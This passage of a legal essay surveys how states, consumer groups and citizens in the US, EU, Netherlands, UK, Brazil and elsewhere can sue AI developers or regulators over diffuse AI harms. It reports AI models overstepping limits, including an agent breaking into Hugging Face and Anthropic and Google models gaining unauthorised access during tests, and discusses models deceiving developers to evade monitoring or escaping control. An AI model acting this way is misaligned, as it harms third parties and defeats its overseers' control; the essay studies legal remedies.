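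Idaho listed a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms it says OpenAI has caused the public, as quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If an Idaho resident had sued over that threat, a federal judge would probably have dismissed the claim as speculation. Idaho's consumer-protection claims do not depend on the threat, so the state can include it and could win without any judge deciding whether it is real.

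British Columbia's suit concerns a single crime, a February 2026 attack that killed people at a school in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province told a federal court in California that OpenAI's staff had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations as dangerous and that the company's leaders had rejected a recommendation to tell the police. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

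A foreign government is in a weaker position than a US state. In 2000 a federal appeals court refused to let Mexico use parens patriae to sue a Maine egg producer over its treatment of Mexican workers. British Columbia would have a stronger case if it sued to recover its own costs, such as medical care for survivors, but that claim would do little to challenge how OpenAI develops its next model.

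### Discretion, politics and state borders

Nobody can force an attorney general to sue. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), a mother wanted Texas to prosecute her child's father for failing to pay support, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that a private citizen has no legal interest in whether the state prosecutes someone else. An attorney general can also settle on terms that people who feared the harm dislike. Fortune reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and adopt stronger child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state, but the settlement did not bind its competitors.

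Money may influence a settlement too. Iowa's attorney general asked to hire a private law firm for the OpenAI case on a contingent fee, which means the firm's pay depends on what the state recovers, according to the office's *Retention of Special Counsel*. This arrangement lets a small office take on a very rich company, but an order to stop training a model would bring in no money. If OpenAI offered a large payment and better parental controls, the demand about self-improving models would be easy to drop.

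Attorneys general from both parties have taken up AI harms. All 15 behind the August letter were Republicans, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*, and so were all but Arizona's among the eight who sued in October. But Bonta is a Democrat, and a coalition of 42 states must include both parties. They agree most on protecting children. Harm to children is easier to explain to voters than a small chance of losing control of AI, and it has many more identifiable victims.

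These lawsuits also need something to have gone wrong already. Suppose a company keeps its agents contained, makes no promises about safety, and is about to train a model that its own engineers think has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control. Parens patriae might let an attorney general sue, but there would be no break-in or false statement to cite, and a nuisance claim would depend entirely on proving the risk. People worried about catastrophe care most about this kind of case, and none of the ten states has had to argue it.

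A state can plausibly represent future generations because it will probably still exist in 2100. Missouri sued partly over the harm the canal would do to its residents later. But the official who decides whether to sue usually faces election every four years.

State borders also limit what a state can control. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raised nearly all of them in other states. That ruling helps a state that wants to set conditions on selling ChatGPT to its residents, but it helps much less with training, which involves no sale. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court said that a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states. OpenAI would surely cite that case against a Florida state court order that controlled research in San Francisco.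 California has the strongest position because OpenAI has its headquarters there.

Congress could also override state law. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. A federal statute could, but if it overrode only laws written specifically for AI, the states could still use the consumer and nuisance law they mostly rely on now. There is some resistance in Washington to protecting the companies. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a law blog's list of the complaints, mentions the Treasury secretary's comment that AI companies would get "no liability shield" for safety risks.

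### Supervising OpenAI's charitable parent

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have another power over OpenAI, because a charity controls it. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit with its main office in San Francisco, and it appoints the board of the company that makes ChatGPT. A charity's money is held for a purpose, and usually no particular person has a right to it. If the directors ignore that purpose, the public generally cannot sue, so the law gives the attorney general the job of enforcing it. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but almost none of the people it is meant to benefit can enforce it themselves.

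Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, used this power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. They agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted several conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can require precautions, including stopping the release of a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

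The two officials were able to step in unusually early, without waiting for an accident or a false advertisement. If the Foundation's directors plainly abandoned the mission, either official could ask a court to intervene. But judges are reluctant to second-guess directors who made a considered decision, and the directors could argue that humanity benefits most if OpenAI reaches advanced AI before less careful rivals do. The committee's power to stop a release also comes late if the danger arises during training, as it did in July. This route applies only to OpenAI, because Google and Meta are ordinary commercial companies and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose but is not a charity.

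### Who enforces SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, let attorneys general enforce rules written for frontier AI. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, report serious incidents, and send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the law, up to $1 million per violation.

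SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody. Separately, they must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody appears to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on the deception rule. These limits may help explain why Bonta put two much older laws on the cover of his complaint.

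New York's attorney general will enforce the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have let the attorney general directly contest a deployment decision, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments to bring the law closer to California's, and these removed the prohibition.

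Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets members of the public sue over a violation, though SB 53 does let employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting dangers. A nonprofit with a qualifying loss might enforce SB 53 indirectly through California's Unfair Competition Law. New York has no equivalent, because its consumer statute lets private people sue only over deceptive practices that injured them. If New York's attorney general decided not to act on a breach of the RAISE Act, a resident could do little in court.

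## Group actions against companies in Europe and Brazil

In the European Union, a consumer organisation can ask a court to stop a company's unlawful practice without having lost money itself or waiting for a public official to act. Brazilian law recognises rights that belong to the public as a whole and lets certain bodies enforce them. The United Kingdom also lets one person sue for a group, but its courts make this difficult when each member would have to prove a loss.

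Two hypothetical cases help compare these systems. In the first, a company sells a chatbot and advertises it as safe for teenagers, but it often gives them dangerous medical advice. In the second, a Californian company is training an unreleased model that its own engineers think has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control.

### The EU's Representative Actions Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), usually called the Representative Actions Directive, requires every EU country to offer at least one procedure for representative actions. These are cases that an authorised body, called a "qualified entity", brings on behalf of consumers, who need not take part.

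An organisation suing in another EU country must meet criteria that are the same across the EU. It must be a nonprofit with a stated purpose of protecting consumers and at least 12 months of public work on their behalf. It must also publish its sources of funding and be independent of businesses with a financial interest in the lawsuit. Each government sets its own criteria for domestic cases, and it may approve an organisation for a single case or authorise a public body. An AI safety group could probably qualify in time, but it might first have to add consumer protection to its statutes.

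The company must have broken one of the EU laws listed in an annex to the directive. These laws include the rules on unfair commercial practices and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The directive covers breaches that "harm or may harm" the collective interests of consumers, so possible harm is enough.

A qualified entity seeking an injunction does not have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss, or that the company acted deliberately or carelessly, because an injunction protects consumers in general from a practice and does not compensate anyone for past harm. A European judge can therefore start with the company's conduct, whereas a US federal judge would first consider whether the plaintiff was injured. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an injunction can also prohibit an imminent practice, so an organisation could sue over a product before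 its release. Compensation is harder to obtain, because individual consumers have to choose whether to take part and national law usually requires them to have suffered a loss.

For cross-border cases, the European Commission publishes a list of qualified entities, and a court in any EU country must accept the list as proof of standing. The court may still examine whether the organisation's purpose justifies the case. A case counts as cross-border only if the organisation sues outside the country that authorised it. A Dutch group that sues a Dublin company in Amsterdam is therefore bringing a domestic case, even if the consumers live all over Europe. EU rules outside the directive determine which country's courts have power over the company, often based on where the harm occurred or may occur.

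The chatbot case fits the directive well because advertising a dangerous chatbot as safe for teenagers is probably an unfair commercial practice. A qualified entity could ask for an injunction without finding a teenager who followed the chatbot's advice.

### What Article 110 of the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to their risks. Article 110 adds the whole Act to the directive's list, as the European Commission's *Article 110* page shows. Since 2 August 2026, when this change took effect, a consumer organisation can rely directly on a breach of the Act, such as a company's failure to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

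The Act's most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many that companies use for hiring or lending. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. The Council of the European Union said complying had turned out to be a heavier burden than expected. Until these rules apply, a consumer organisation would have to challenge a biased hiring system under other laws. The delay makes much less difference to general chatbots and frontier models, which usually count as high-risk only if someone sells them for one of the listed uses.

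Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control, and to report serious incidents. Article 110 makes no exception for these duties, so a consumer group could argue that it may enforce them. But the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce this part of the law, and a developer would surely argue that this excludes consumer groups. The developer could also argue that the directive covers a listed law only "to the extent that" its provisions protect consumers, while these duties protect society in general. The second argument seems weaker, since consumers would be among those killed in a catastrophe. No court appears to have ruled on either argument.

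The directive defines a consumer as a natural person acting outside her trade or profession, which excludes a company whose servers an AI agent has hacked. It is less clear whether this definition covers someone who never used a model but might die in an epidemic that the model helped to start. It does not cover people who have not yet been born.

Consumer groups mostly cannot challenge an unreleased model, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set threshold of computing power, and this duty could arise during training. But even if a consumer group could enforce it, the developer would only have to notify the Commission and would not have to stop training.

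### Meta's training data in Cologne

The GDPR applies to some AI training because it regulates how companies use personal data, whether or not a product is on sale. Under Article 80, a person can ask a nonprofit to file a complaint or sue on their behalf. EU countries may also let a nonprofit act without anyone's request, though not to claim compensation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a German case against Meta that a consumer association using this option does not have to name a victim or prove damage. It is enough that the company's use of data is liable to affect the rights of identifiable people.

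A consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tried to use these powers to stop Meta from training its AI models on what adults in the EU had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had announced that the training would start on 27 May 2025. The association sent Meta a warning on 30 April and applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency injunction on 12 May, according to a later German judgment that PPC Land (2025) published in translation. Taylor Wessing's *OLG Köln zu Training von Meta KI Modellen mit Nutzerdaten* (2025) reports that the court refused the injunction on 23 May and that Meta began training four days later.

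The judges thought Meta did not need its users' consent. They accepted that training AI was a legitimate purpose, that it required large amounts of data, and that Meta had no less intrusive way to do it that was equally effective (heise online's *Urgent decision*). Users had known about the plan since the previous year and could object. The association had also argued that Meta would break the EU's Digital Markets Act by combining data from its different services. The judges rejected this because Meta was not linking one person's data across services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued ruling in Consumer Advice Center NRW eV*.

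Posts often contain information about people who never agreed to appear in them. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the judges thought the intrusion on these people was fairly minor and that a specific disadvantage to them was unlikely. The judges were less confident about sensitive information, such as a post about a friend's illness. They thought the GDPR's ban on using such information would apply only once the friend asked for its removal, but were "not entirely sure", heise online's *Cologne ruling* reported. The emergency decision is final, but the association could still bring a full case.

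The association lost, but it got a court to examine a development decision before training began, which Tamlyn Hunt did not achieve in Hawaii. The court ruled within eleven days. In August 2025, a court in Schleswig rejected a similar emergency request from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because SOMI had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent.

Privacy law would still be a poor tool against a dangerous model. If the association had won, Meta could have trained the same model on other data. A privacy group might have nothing to challenge if a developer relied on licensed books and computer-generated text, however dangerous the resulting model was.

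### Dutch lawsuits for public ideals

The Netherlands lets a much wider range of organisations sue. Its collective actions law, WAMCA, took effect in 2020 and allows a foundation or association to protect "similar interests of other persons", in the translation of the Netherlands Commercial Court's *Act on the disposition of collective compensation claims in a collective action* (2019). Those people do not have to be consumers, and the defendant may be a company or the government. Dutch legislators thought WAMCA already met most of the directive's requirements and made only limited changes, according to Chambers' *Collective Redress & Class Actions 2025* (2025).

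To meet the requirement of similar interests, claims must be suitable for one court to deal with together. In a case about TikTok, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that large differences between users did not prevent this, because a judge could sort them into categories (Houthoff's *Hof Amsterdam oordeelt over rechtsmacht, vergoeding van immateriele schade*). In a 2021 climate case against Shell, a court in The Hague accepted a claim for Dutch residents but not for the world's population, which it thought climate change would affect in too many different ways. An AI catastrophe would affect people more uniformly, which would help to show similar interests in Amsterdam, although it weakens a statistical claim to standing in Washington.

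An organisation must also be representative of the people it sues for, and the test is strict when it seeks money. The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation, sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce for €500 for each of ten million internet users, or €5 billion in total. An appeals court accepted that a "not insignificant" number of people supported the case. But in July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court required support from a sufficiently large part of the whole group, and doubted that anonymous "likes" on a website came from members of that group (Lagro, *WAMCA Supreme Court ruling*, 2026).

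Judges can apply a lighter test when deciding whether to admit a lawsuit with an idealistic purpose, if the organisation bringing it does not claim damages. An organisation that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe loses little by giving up damages. *Five years of WAMCA* (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025), an official evaluation, found that courts had admitted 25 actions under the lighter test by April 2025 and only 10 under the ordinary one. No court had yet ordered compensation for a whole group under the new law.

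One objection to the lighter test is that a small foundation can claim to speak for millions of people who may disagree with it. For example, many Dutch people might want the AI model that a foundation is trying to stop. Researchers who studied the law for the government recommended that judges check whether an organisation is suited to represent the interests at stake, without counting its supporters. In a letter to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, the government left any change to the next cabinet. Campaigners object to a different part of the law, under which a judgment binds everyone in a closely defined group except those who opt out. Bureau Clara Wichmann's *De Obstakels van de WAMCA voor Ideele Acties* (2024) argues that defining such a group is often unrealistic when an organisation sues for an ideal. It is also hard to see how one resident could opt out of an order that prevents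 a catastrophe.

### The Dutch orders against Grok and Meta

In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of the social network X could edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Many used it to undress people in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, sued xAI and two companies that run X because it thought regulators were acting too slowly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026).

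The Amsterdam District Court (2026) applied the lighter test. The judge did not require Offlimits to name its supporters or show how many people the images affected. He accepted that Offlimits could act for "future" victims and against abusive images of children who do not exist. In an American federal court, it would have no injured person to present for either claim.

The companies said they had already blocked such images. But on 9 March, three days before the hearing, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, without any check that he had consented. The companies also undermined their case by arguing that nobody could guarantee that every such image would be blocked. The judge found reasonable doubt about the safeguards and held that this was enough for an order. He also rejected the argument that users were responsible for the images, because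 xAI controlled the tool and was the right party to prevent them.

On 26 March 2026, just over a month after Offlimits served its summons, the judge prohibited xAI from digitally undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing child abuse images in the Netherlands. He also barred X from offering Grok while Grok violated the ban. Each of the three companies faces penalties of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) says the order in effect applies worldwide, since Grok does not check where a victim lives. That may be true for now, but xAI could try to add such a check.

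The pictures of real people broke the GDPR, but for images of fictional children the judge relied on the Dutch Civil Code, which can make conduct unlawful if it violates unwritten standards of proper behaviour. An organisation can therefore challenge an AI company in the Netherlands even when no statute covers what the company did. Legislators may also add rules after such a scandal. On the day of the ruling, the European Parliament voted by 569 to 45 for an EU-wide ban on AI services that undress people without consent (The Brussels Times, *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent*, 2026).

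A second Dutch case concerned damage to public information. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram kept switching users back to feeds an algorithm had chosen based on their personal profiles. In October 2025, shortly before a national election, a judge ordered Meta to keep a user's choice of a feed without profiling, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. The Gerechtshof Amsterdam (2026), the city's court of appeal, upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. It held that the case was still urgent after the election because it protected people's freedom to gather information. No user had to prove that the feed had misled them or changed their vote.

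A Dutch parents' group should have little trouble challenging the chatbot that gives teenagers bad advice. It could probably also get a court to consider the model in training if it sued to protect people who live in the Netherlands. The group might argue that creating a 1 percent risk of losing control of such a model breaches the unwritten duty of care. Dutch judges apply that duty partly by weighing how likely and how serious an accident would be against the burden of preventing it. This test comes from a 1965 case about a man who fell through a cellar hatch that a deliveryman had left open in an Amsterdam café. Unlike the federal rules on standing, this test lets a judge treat a small chance of enormous harm as serious.

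The main problem would be geography. The judge in the Grok case refused to rule on whether X could distribute images of fictional children outside the Netherlands, and a Dutch judge might be even more reluctant to regulate a data centre in Texas. Another problem would be that a company might simply pay the penalty, since a cap of €10 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Bits of Freedom had asked for a cap of €100 million, but the appeals court saw too little reason for one that high.

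### Proof of individual damage in the United Kingdom

In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), Richard Lloyd, a former director of the consumer group Which?, sued Google on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users, alleging that it had secretly tracked their browsing in 2011 and 2012. English court rules let one person represent everyone with the "same interest" in a claim. Lloyd suggested £750 for each user, or about £3 billion in total. He argued that all of them had lost control of their data and should get the same amount, without proof of what had happened to each person.

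The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Lloyd's claim against Google. The judges held that the data protection law then in force gave compensation only for financial loss or distress caused by a breach, not for loss of control of data alone. Each claim would therefore have needed proof of what Google had done with that person's data and how it had harmed them, and gathering that proof would have cost far more than the claims were worth. Lloyd could have asked for a declaration that Google had broken the law, after which each user could have claimed compensation separately, but the firm financing his case would have earned nothing from a declaration.

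A later claim against Google and its AI company DeepMind failed for a similar reason. Andrew Prismall sued on behalf of about 1.6 million people after a London hospital trust gave DeepMind their medical records to develop an app that warned doctors about kidney injuries. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal ended the case because the patients' circumstances differed. For example, some had made their illness public and so might have had no claim for misuse of private information.

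The UK has also declined to let nonprofits sue over data protection unless the people affected ask them to, so a British equivalent of Offlimits would find it harder to act for unnamed victims. In July 2026 the British MP Jess Asato, who sued over sexualised images of herself, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). An order in her favour might also protect others, but it would depend on an identifiable person having been willing to sue.

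*Lloyd* mainly limits claims for compensation. Which? can ask a court to stop some breaches of consumer law, so it might be able to challenge the chatbot's advertising. But the model in training has no customers, and representing the whole population would not help, because each member would still need their own legal claim. English judges grant injunctions against future harm, but they usually want proof that the danger is imminent, and a 1 percent chance would probably not satisfy them.

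### Brazil's diffuse rights

Brazil's Consumer Code of 1990 gives diffuse harm a legal category of its own. Article 81 separates three kinds of shared rights:

- **Diffuse rights** belong to an indeterminate number of people connected only by circumstances, and nobody can divide them into individual shares. Everyone exposed to a misleading television advertisement has such a right.
- **Collective rights** are also indivisible, but they belong to a group with a legal relationship, such as the customers of one bank who object to a term in its contracts.
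- **Homogeneous individual rights** belong to separate people whose losses have a common origin, such as patients injured by the same medicine.

Damage to public information closely fits Brazil's definition of harm to a diffuse right. American courts may dismiss a lawsuit because everyone shares the plaintiff's complaint, but in Brazil that helps to show that the right is diffuse.

Brazil's 1985 law on public civil actions lets public prosecutors, public defenders, governments and associations enforce diffuse rights, but not individuals. An association must normally have existed for at least a year and have a relevant purpose, though a judge can waive the one-year requirement when the public interest is clear. An association that loses does not have to pay the other side's legal fees unless it sued in bad faith. Brazilian prosecutors are independent of the government and, much like an American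 attorney general with a subpoena, can demand documents before suing.

In August 2018 the Brazilian Institute for Consumer Protection (IDEC) sued ViaQuatro, which runs a metro line in São Paulo, under this law. ViaQuatro had put cameras in the advertising screens on its platform doors to estimate passengers' age, sex and emotional reaction from their faces. It said the system did not identify anybody. IDEC argued that passengers had not agreed to take part in market research and could hardly avoid it on their way to work.

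A judge ordered the cameras off in September 2018. In 2021 the court prohibited ViaQuatro from collecting such data without passengers' consent and ordered it to pay R$100,000 for harm to the public. An appeals court raised this to R$500,000 in 2023; IDEC had requested R$100 million. Under the 1985 law, such money goes to a public fund, not to the passengers. IDEC did not have to show that any passenger had lost money because of the cameras, and Brazil's general data protection law was not yet in force when IDEC sued.

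The cameras were already in use, so that case is closer to a challenge to the released chatbot than to one against the model in training. IDEC or a prosecutor could challenge the chatbot under the Consumer Code, which prohibits misleading advertising and the sale of products that a company knows, or should know, are highly dangerous. That ban on sales would not cover an unreleased model. The public's interest in not losing control of AI could well count as a diffuse right, but the 1985 law only provides a way to sue and does not itself prohibit risky training. A prosecutor would have to find a rule against it elsewhere, perhaps in the general law on liability for dangerous activities, and then persuade a Brazilian judge to apply that rule to work done in California.

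Brazilian law suits uncertain risks in one respect. If a court rejects a diffuse claim because the evidence was too weak, any authorised body can bring the same claim again with new evidence. A prosecutor who failed to prove that a model was dangerous could therefore sue again the next year with safety test results or the record of an escape.

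## Making a government or regulator act

A group that cannot sue an AI company may be able to sue a government instead, over a decision it made or failed to make. An order against a regulator can also affect a whole industry. The EU's own courts are among the strictest about who may bring such a case, while courts in India, Kenya and South Africa let almost anyone sue in the public interest.

### The Plaumann test in the EU courts

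In 1962 the European Commission refused to let West Germany cut its import duty on clementines. Plaumann, a fruit importer in Hamburg, asked the Court of Justice to annul the refusal. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963) the court ruled that the company could not bring the case. The Commission had addressed its decision to West Germany, so anyone else had to show that the decision affected them through some characteristic that set them apart from everybody else. Plaumann failed this test because anyone could import clementines.

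The EU treaties still require most challengers to show this "individual concern". An exception added in 2009 covers some general rules that apply without further measures, but not legislation. Oddly, this means that the more people a decision affects, the fewer can challenge it. If the Commission let a developer keep a risky model on the market in return for weak safety commitments, the developer could challenge those commitments in court. A citizen who thought the commitments were too weak could not show individual concern, because the decision would affect about 450 million other people in the same way.

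The claimants in *Carvalho* asked the court to reconsider the Plaumann test. They were ten families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji and an association of young Sami people in Sweden. They thought three EU climate laws from 2018 were too weak. The laws aimed to cut emissions by 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, and they wanted at least 50 percent. They argued that climate change hurt each of them in a different way. Armando Carvalho, for example, had lost his trees in Portugal's 2017 forest fires. They also argued that the test gives people less protection as a harm becomes more widespread.

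The Court of Justice rejected both arguments in March 2021. It held that climate change affects everyone in some way, so being affected differently does not single anyone out. It also held that judges cannot set aside a condition in the treaties, even when fundamental rights are at stake. The families could go to their national courts, which can ask the Court of Justice whether an EU law is valid.

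That indirect route would help with some AI disputes. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system in early 2027 might sue in a national court and argue that the EU had no right to postpone its rules on such systems. The route would help much less with frontier models, because the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules on them. If the Commission does nothing about a dangerous model, there is usually no national decision to challenge.

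### The review right of environmental groups

Environmental groups can avoid the Plaumann test by using the Aarhus Regulation, named after a 1998 treaty on environmental rights. It lets a nonprofit ask an EU institution to review its own decision, or failure to make one, that may break environmental law. The group must have worked on environmental protection for at least two years, and it has eight weeks to ask. The institution must reply with reasons, normally within another 16 weeks. Because the institution addresses its reply to the group, the group can challenge that reply in the EU courts without showing that the decision affects it more than anyone else.

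Since 2023, members of the public can also request a review if they show a sufficient public interest and have the support of 4,000 people across at least five EU countries. The right does not cover legislation, so it would not have helped the Carvalho families.

TestBioTech, a German group that monitors biotechnology, used this right when the Commission authorised genetically modified soybeans. The Commission refused to consider most of its objections because they concerned health, not the environment. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the refusal, since changes in a plant can affect health through the environment. The court made the Commission reconsider the objections but did not decide whether the soybeans were safe. Even a ruling this limited would be useful to an AI safety group.

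AI law has no equivalent. A nonprofit cannot make the Commission explain why it has left a particular model on the market. The Aarhus Regulation would cover an AI decision only if the decision might break environmental law, for instance a decision about data centres' energy use.

### Sufficient interest and public-interest standing

In the United Kingdom, someone who applies for judicial review needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter. Judges interpret this generously, as they did in the Aberdeen bypass case. In a 1994 case, a campaign group called the World Development Movement challenged £234 million of British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. Its members had no more at stake than other taxpayers. The High Court let the group sue because the issue was important, the group knew the subject well and nobody else was likely to bring the case. The court then ruled that the aid was unlawful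 because the project was economically unsound.

In 2022, however, the High Court refused to let the Good Law Project, which brings cases on many subjects, challenge how ministers had filled senior posts during the Covid pandemic. The judges thought a broadly worded mission could not entitle a group to sue over everything. They did let the Runnymede Trust, a racial equality charity, bring its claim about discrimination. A group with a long record of work on AI would therefore have a better chance of being allowed to sue than a general campaigner. It would also need an official decision to contest, but the British government does not license frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers.

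India's Supreme Court went further in *S.P. Gupta v Union of India* (1981), which let any member of the public acting in good faith sue on behalf of people too poor or disadvantaged to do so themselves. Indian judges have treated letters as petitions. They also hear public-interest cases about the environment and government misconduct, and sometimes order people who bring frivolous cases to pay costs.

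Kenya's 2010 constitution and South Africa's 1996 constitution expressly let a person or association sue in the public interest when someone has violated or threatened a constitutional right, so the harm need not have happened yet. South African judges ask, among other things, how many people the conduct affects and whether the order would protect people in future. A wide harm therefore counts in the challenger's favour, the reverse of the Plaumann test. In 2017 two nonprofits, Earthlife Africa and a religious environmental group, persuaded a court in Cape Town to set aside the government's plans to buy 9.6 gigawatts of nuclear power, without having to estimate anyone's risk of dying in an accident. The court did so largely because officials had not consulted the public.

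Kenya's bill of rights binds private persons as well as the state. In April 2025 a Kenyan judge ruled that local courts could hear a case against Meta brought by two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group. They allege that Facebook's algorithm promoted posts that fuelled violence in Ethiopia. A bill of rights that binds private persons and a court that will hear a rights group's case are probably the most promising combination for someone worried about an AI harm spread across many people, although a Kenyan court's order would be hard to enforce in California.

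### Complaints and alerts under the AI Act

The EU's procedure for complaints about AI is as open as any of these, but it leads to much less. Article 85 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks products on the market. According to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, a complainant needs no specific interest in the matter. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that public-interest organisations can complain too.

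Most complaints go to a national authority. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, deals with systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying model, and with AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets out this division and some exceptions, including for critical infrastructure.

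The AI Office does not accept complaints about alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. These articles contain the rules for general-purpose models, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. A member of the public can complain that a chatbot did not identify itself as a machine, but not that its developer ignored a risk of losing control of the model. Article 85 is worded to cover breaches of the whole Act, so the exclusion is arguably too broad. The Commission would presumably answer that enforcing the model rules is a separate task from market surveillance.

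Companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model can complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to explain why they qualify and to describe the suspected breach in enough detail for it to be assessed. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the accused developer can read it to prepare a defence. A start-up whose product runs on Claude may therefore not want to accuse Anthropic. A nonprofit might try to qualify by offering a simple tool built on the model it is worried about, though the Commission might regard that as a trick.

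Employees and others who work with AI providers can report violations anonymously through a separate tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They are more likely than outsiders to know what happened during training.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can report a danger before it harms anyone. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU. The AI Office may then evaluate the model and ask for its source code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market.

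Of everyone given a role in the AI Act, the panel comes closest to being able to speak for the whole public about a small chance of catastrophe. But it does not have to issue an alert, and the Commission can ignore any alert it receives. Members of the public have no right to make the panel consider their concerns. The word "concrete" may also rule out alerts based on a general fear of superintelligence, although a test in which a model escaped its environment should qualify.

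### When a complaint leads nowhere

Authorities must take Article 85 complaints "into account", but the AI Act does not set a deadline for deciding them or entitle the complainant to a decision. The July amendment says only that the AI Office "may" use its powers after a complaint. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. A complainant could try to persuade a national authority to make such a request, but the Office would reply to the authority.

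EU privacy law is much stricter with regulators. Someone who complains to a data protection authority can take the authority to court if it gives them no news of the complaint within three months. In EU competition law, a complainant with a legitimate interest can insist on a reasoned decision if the complaint is rejected, and then challenge that decision. Someone who sued the Commission for failing to act under the AI Act would face much the same obstacle as the clementine importer, because the EU treaties let private parties sue over inaction only if the missing measure would have been addressed to them or of individual concern to them.

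A disappointed complainant can write to the European Ombudsman, but the Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to act. The complainant can also ask a consumer group to sue the company under Article 110. If a national authority ignores the complaint, national law determines whether a court can intervene. *Recital 170*, part of the Act's introductory text, assumes that existing law already provides effective remedies to people whose rights AI systems harm. This is plausible when the harm is to a rejected job applicant, but much less plausible when it is to public information.

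Some inaction may reflect a shortage of staff. Christoph reports that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and cites a study by Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, that recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. A court could order an understaffed office to answer a letter, but the order would not give it the engineers to evaluate a model.

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

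The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. Other developers disclosed similar incidents. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that a Google model also gained unauthorised access to three companies, after guessing login details that it treated as permitted in the test.

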